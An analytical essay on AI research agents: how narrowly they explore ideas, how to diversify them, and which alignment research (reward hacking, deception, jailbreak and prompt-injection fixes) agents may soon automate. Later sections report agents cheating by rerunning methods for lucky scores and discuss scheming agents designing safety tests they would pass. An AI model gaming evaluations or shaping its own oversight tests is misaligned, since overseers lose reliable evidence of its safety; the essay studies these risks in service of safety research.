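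Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared agents with people. They generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, using five models and five ways of organizing the agents. On average, two AI ideas in the same area were 0.554 apart, 7.5% less than the 0.599 between two papers by human researchers. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart, so mixing models closed about a third of the gap. GPT-5.4, by far the most capable of the five models, produced the least varied ideas.

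Each agent began with five papers, and its ideas also stayed closer to those five than did later human papers that cited at least one of them. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the five papers defined the agent's topic, whereas a human paper may cite one of them only in passing.

So the agents in this study had a narrower range of ideas than human researchers, but not drastically narrower. The average distance between ideas measures how spread out they are, but not whether there are some that no agent ever proposes, which would be a more serious problem.

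### Found several times or not at all

Suppose four companies each set a thousand agents to work on the same 100 open questions. The agents are inclined to try approaches that could solve 60 of the questions, and each company has a 90% chance of solving any given one of those 60 within a year. None of the agents will try the approaches that could solve the other 40.

Between them, the four companies solve 60 of the 100 questions, and each solves 54 on average. Nearly all of those 60 are solved by at least two companies, and about 39 are solved by all four. If each company still solved 54 questions but its successes were independent of the others', the four together would solve about 96.

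Similar agents therefore make some results almost certain to be found anyway, often several times, without making other results any more likely to be found. Perhaps this happened when two companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. If every company doubled its number of agents, its chance of answering each of the 60 questions would rise from 90% to 99%, while its chance on the other 40 would stay at zero. A human researcher can learn very little from the number of agents without knowing which group a problem belongs to.

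The real division is less sharp, but one experiment gives some idea of it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) chose three recent machine-learning papers, divided the papers' findings into 33 parts and gave agents only the research questions and the materials for experiments. The agents had no internet access. They worked in a system called Station, in teams of six that combined models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The teams shared an archive of their own papers.

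On average, the teams rediscovered 63% of the findings. They did well on initial observations but much less well on the explanations that build on them. In one task, they usually detected that a game-playing AI was forming plans, but they missed that it planned both forwards and backwards. In another, they rarely worked out how a certain kind of network abruptly discards old information. Combining three companies' models did not remove these gaps.

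In a separate task without a target paper, the agents found that a hidden preference passes from one model to another most strongly when training can change a medium-sized part of the second model. Human researchers reported the same pattern at about the same time, so the agents were a second discoverer of that result.

The 63% is an average over whole teams that started with a good question, and choosing the question may have been the hardest part of the original work. Some models may have seen one of the papers in training, since it appeared in 2025. But other systems built on the same or similar models recovered only 14–21% of the findings, so memory can't explain much of Station's success. How people organize agents evidently affects which results the agents can find.

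### Ways to restore variety

The easiest way to reduce duplication among agents is to give them different starting points. In Wen and colleagues' study, agents closed 97% of the gap when each was given a vague suggestion, compared with just under 70% without suggestions. Ning and colleagues more than tripled the number of distinct proposals by replacing ten identical agents with ten specialists.

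A shared archive can also reduce duplication. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025), 16 agents searched data on three kinds of cancer for 40 rounds. When the agents worked alone and saw only their own past results, they converged on a narrow set of genes, and almost half of their findings overlapped substantially. When they could also read each other's papers and find collaborators, they explored more widely, and the 25 top-rated findings contained no duplicates. An expert also judged these findings more novel and of higher quality.

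Wen and colleagues' agents could also read each other's work, yet those without separate starting points still converged. Different rewards may explain this. Wen's agents were trying to raise a single score, so it made sense to build on the current leader's method. In Liu's system, other agents reviewed each paper partly for originality, and only the better half entered the archive, so repeating a known result was not rewarded. Knowing what others have done leads agents, like human researchers, to spread out only if they gain by doing something different.

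Novelty filters apply the same principle automatically. He and colleagues made their research loops favour neglected kinds of edit and reject any edit too similar to the last 200 accepted edits. With these measures, the number of different kinds of edit fell by 28% over a run, compared with 68% without them. A third measure, which undid changes when the loop's gains ran too far ahead of an outside test, reduced the fall to 21%. The share of the gains that held up on a further, untouched test rose from 41% to 74%, and the loop's own score improved almost as fast as before. Simply making the model's choices more random hardly helped.

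Other attempts to add variety have had mixed results:

- **Different models and personas.** Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two agents with different models and personas answered test questions slightly better than 16 identical ones. They used small models and questions with known answers, so this is only indirect evidence about research.
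- **Expert roles.** Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal. Fifty proposals from groups playing junior researchers were as varied as 8.1 completely different ones. When the agents played experts from different fields, the figure was only 4.7, although the proposals were of slightly higher quality.
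- **Instructions to be bold.** In a study of product ideas, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), an agent that made existing ideas bolder greatly reduced their variety. Letting people choose the problem and AI propose the solution worked much better, but people working without AI still had the most varied ideas.
- **Individual quirks.** A thousand agents with different quirks covered a wider range than any other set-up in an open-ended search for images, according to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026). However, 10–20% of what they collected was meaningless patterns.
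- **Training.** *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes training a small model to explore unfamiliar directions. Its coverage of seven broad types of research rose from 0.74 to 0.94, where 1 would mean using all seven equally.

It is therefore fairly easy to make agents' proposals more varied, but harder to get varied proposals that are useful. Du and Chung asked an author of one of their three papers to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper. The author gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details.

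Most of these methods also do more to spread out the agents within one team than to make one company's agents differ from another's. If every company asks its own model for a list of research directions, the lists may be similar. Lists written by people may overlap too, because the people have often read the same papers. To find what its rivals' agents will miss, a company needs directions from another source, perhaps a researcher whose view of the problem is unpopular.

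## Which human safety research would AI agents soon do anyway?

AI agents are already good at safety problems where a computer can score each attempt, but they are less reliable when a person has to judge the quality of the work. Agents may therefore be only days behind a researcher who finds a better way to stop a chatbot from flattering its users, but years behind one who learns how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims.

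### Ten faults with a score

The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten common faults in small language models. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published methods, and five others then worked on a fix in parallel for up to 48 hours.

Each of the five agents proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitoring agent checked the code, the agent that proposed the method trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read each other's results on a shared forum and leaderboard. Across all their runs, they proposed 1,601 methods.

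Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. They used the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not score well by improving on only one. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

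For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

| Fault | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Hours until the agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 0 (all human ideas scored zero) |
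| Deception | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 (all human ideas scored zero) |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 (the only human idea damaged other abilities) |
| Hallucination (claims that a source does not support) | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No human ideas |
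| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 7.4 |

The agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, or 8.6 hours on the four faults where a human idea scored above zero without damaging other abilities. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130 in model fees, compared with up to $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

The agents' methods also worked outside the tests the agents had practised on. For every fault, the top method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the faults when the models were tested with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

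### Was it a fair contest?

The agents had a large advantage because they could see their scores and try again, while the researchers each submitted an idea and never learned how it had done. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) call the human methods "one-shot" in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a version of the same paper. They do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they point out that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

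The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores per fault, so it is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would typically be about eight points too high. An error of that size could decide a close comparison, but it can't explain a result like the one on jailbreaks, where the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best of seven human ideas closed 10%.

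On deception, the agents' best method scored only 20% higher than the best human idea, which came from a person who had only one try. The averages were further apart. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, compared with 20% for the six human ideas.

The unfairness of giving agents 150 tries matters less for judging replaceability, because they will have that many in real life too. If a researcher had kept a moderately good fix for deception to themselves, agents would probably have produced one that scored at least as well within a day. It might have been a different fix, which is fine for a user who wants a more honest model but not for a scientist who wants to know why the first one worked.

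### Did the agents need human ideas?

Chen and colleagues also started each of 30 runs from one human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

That conflicts with the April study by Wen and colleagues, in which different starting points seemed to help. But the April result may have been luck, and the two studies used different problems. For a well-studied fault such as sycophancy, the literature already points to a good method, and all the agents in the August study read the same survey of that literature.

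The agents converged on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On two other faults, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it began to score better, so they were not simply stuck.

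In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. The winning methods scored at least as well as before on the main benchmarks, but in the Petri conversations the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. By the same ratings, the human ideas were slightly less novel than those the agents produced without the novelty requirement.

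The agents' success still depended on published human work. On sycophancy, removing the literature survey lowered the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%, and removing the shared forum lowered it from 23% to 17%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two starting figures differ by six points, so chance could explain much of these drops. The study can't show that agents would have found the main method for sycophancy if nobody had published it in 2023, but it does show that people who improve on such a method now compete with very fast agents.

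### Problems without a score

Chen and colleagues distinguish the research that agents would soon do anyway by whether a benchmark or an automated audit can measure success. They contrast their ten faults with problems such as scalable oversight and getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. Some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve.

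Researchers can measure other faults, but only slowly. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for days, each test of a fix also takes days. Five agents could try 150 methods in two days when training took half an hour. If each trial took a week, they would need 30 weeks, unless someone paid for more agents and computers.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that the lack of a score for some tasks creates danger as well as delay. It calls a task "crisp" if experts can agree on whether someone has succeeded, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if there is no clear standard. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus, but the dangerous ones are those that people consistently misjudge.

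They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is safe, and people gradually hand over more of the research. They assume the agents are not scheming, but argue that the agents could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, for two main reasons.

First, nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real case.

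Second, someone has to combine the evidence, and much of it may share a flaw. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the next model is scheming, and each of ten reassuring papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5%. So similar agents can create false confidence in a result as well as miss other results.

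Human researchers make mistakes of both kinds. Bowkis and colleagues think the agents' mistakes will be harder to catch, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

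In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and their successors abandoned the idea without anyone coming to harm. If researchers are wrong about whether a powerful AI system is safe, they might discover the error only after people have started to rely on the system.

Chen and colleagues cite this argument and reply that their project avoids the problem because it uses benchmarks, not people's opinions, to judge whether a fix works. Benchmarks can show which of two methods scores higher, but that doesn't establish that they measure the right thing. Closing 96% of the gap on reward hacking in a small model is weak evidence that a much more capable model would not find a new way to exploit its instructions.

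Anthropic's test on a larger model has the same limitation. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet was optimizing Opus's score on that same audit, and a model can do well on ten known faults and still have others.

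### How good is the agents' judgement?

If agents soon become good judges of research, the distinction between problems with and without a score may not last. The evidence on whether they will is conflicting.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested "experimental taste", the ability to choose informative experiments and learn from them. They gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, with 40 hours of computing on one chip for each attempt. A separate agent wrote all the code, so participants only had to design experiments and interpret the results. Unlike the researchers in the August study, these experts could revise their ideas as they went.

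Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months.

Yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard that Epoch AI, a research organisation, expects of its own employees on tasks drawn from its work. In this November round, the models' research tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. In the previous round, a month earlier, the two best models met about 65% of the grading criteria on 11 tasks, which included designing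 graphics and drafting short research articles (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

The results conflict partly because the tests left different work to the model. *TasteVal* gave the model a fixed problem and a score showing whether each experiment had helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two older models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency roughly halved. The drop could be chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so we don't know how much a person's efficiency would have fallen.

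The two tests' findings on interpreting results are more similar than their headlines suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models were worse than experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest human participants measured how much the score varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A model can therefore waste less computing than an expert and still interpret its results poorly.

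The human submissions were not clearly more original than the AI ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions.

Two other tests come closer to measuring whether models can choose what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

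The other test measures almost directly whether agents would suggest what people go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers published in four areas of AI and computing. The models fell well short of the human researchers, mainly in turning a direction into a concrete approach rather than in finding the direction. Many agents could therefore work on a researcher's topic and still miss that researcher's result. None of the four areas was AI safety, where the shortfall may be larger or smaller.

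### What the arrival of agents does to the odds

Suppose human rivals would find a safety result at a combined rate of 0.03 a year, and capable agents arrive in two years. If the agents then add a rate of 1 a year, the total over five years is 5 × 0.03 + 3 × 1 = 3.15. The chance that someone else finds the result within five years is 1 − exp(−3.15), or 96%. If the agents add only 0.05 a year, the total is 0.30 and the chance is 26%.

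| Agents' rate after two years | Found anyway within 2 years | Found anyway within 5 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 6% | 14% | 33 years |
| 0.05 a year | 6% | 26% | 14 years |
| 1 a year | 6% | 96% | 2.9 years |

These rates are only illustrative, but a problem with a good benchmark is closer to the last row, and one that requires difficult judgement may be closer to the middle row. For some of the ten faults in the August study, agents can in effect already do the research.

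Project length also matters. If a researcher needs two years to finish, and nobody else has found the result by then, fast agents would find it about a year later on average, and slow agents more than twelve years later. A long project on an easily measured problem is therefore a poor choice for someone who expects capable agents soon.

The arrival date is also uncertain. If agents come in four years instead of two, the chance that the result is found within five years falls from 96% to 68% at the high rate, and from 26% to 18% at the low rate. Someone who stops work because they expect agents to do it soon is relying on the arrival date as well as the agents' ability.

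If people need the result within two years, the chance is 6% in every row, however good the agents are after that.

### What should people do before then?

One option is to leave the work to the agents. Anthropic comes closest to this position, arguing that automating alignment research is becoming more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research must keep pace. It also suggests that Claude might one day align its own successors. Bowkis and colleagues mention 2025 proposals by Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer on how to hand over alignment research safely. Neither Anthropic's argument nor these proposals amount to telling people to stop work and wait.

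A researcher who would otherwise spend a year tuning training methods against existing benchmarks can reasonably wait for agents to do that work. Waiting is less reasonable when a flaw in a model is harming users now, or when the research would give agents something to build on, as the 2023 paper on sycophancy did.

The second option is to start with the work that must be done before agents take over the research. Bowkis and colleagues support this option. They argue that developers must be able to rely on agents to do hard-to-judge tasks well the first time, and that neither of the two leading approaches is ready. One is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, which requires a way to predict when it will. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, but existing methods do not combine uncertain answers well when those answers share the same errors.

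People can't safely leave research to AI agents when they need the results in order to trust those agents. If a company asks its agents to invent a test for hidden aims, agents with hidden aims could design one that they would pass. Even honest agents could build their own mistakes into the test. In either case, the company would have no independent reason to believe a reassuring result.

Agents can still help in some ways. If an agent proves a theorem about an oversight method, a computer can check the proof whether or not anyone trusts the agent. Agents can also run experiments that people have designed and can repeat. People still need to decide whether the theorem's assumptions hold for real models, and whether the experiments would reveal the problem they fear. On present evidence, this work is both the hardest to replace and the most urgent.

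The third option is to leave the search for methods to agents, and have people choose problems, build tests and check results. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Human directions made no difference in their results, which suggests that people may not be needed to choose directions once the benchmarks exist. People are more likely to be needed to decide which faults deserve a benchmark.

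Building a test can also change how replaceable other people's work is. In the example, a test that raised the agents' rate from 0.05 to 1 would raise the five-year chance of a solution from 26% to 96%. It would bring the solution forward by about eleven years on average, even if the person who built the test never worked on the solution.

That assumes the test is good. When Chen and colleagues had agents practise on only one benchmark, the improvements did not carry over to others. A poor test for hidden aims could be worse than none, because agents would quickly find ways to pass it and people might take the result as proof of safety. A useful project would therefore include several different tests and keep some hidden from the agents.

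A safety researcher who builds a test of judgement may also speed up capabilities research. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that it was almost the same as a general benchmark of research taste, which Anthropic could use to improve its models. One of *TASTE*'s creators replied that progress on one hard-to-check kind of research may not carry over to others, and that models would already be much stronger if it did.

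People will find it difficult to check agents' work as fast as agents produce it. Someone who spent an hour on each of the 1,601 short papers from the August study would need about 40 working weeks. Chen and colleagues used other agents to look for cheating and found it in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. The agents often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, but more capable agents may not.

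Agents could also soon take over much of the routine work of building and checking tests if two projects suggested by Chen and colleagues succeed. One is a system that turns a few examples of a new fault into a full test. The other would use agents to develop better ways of monitoring other agents. People would still need some evidence from outside the test-building system that its tests detect the faults that matter.
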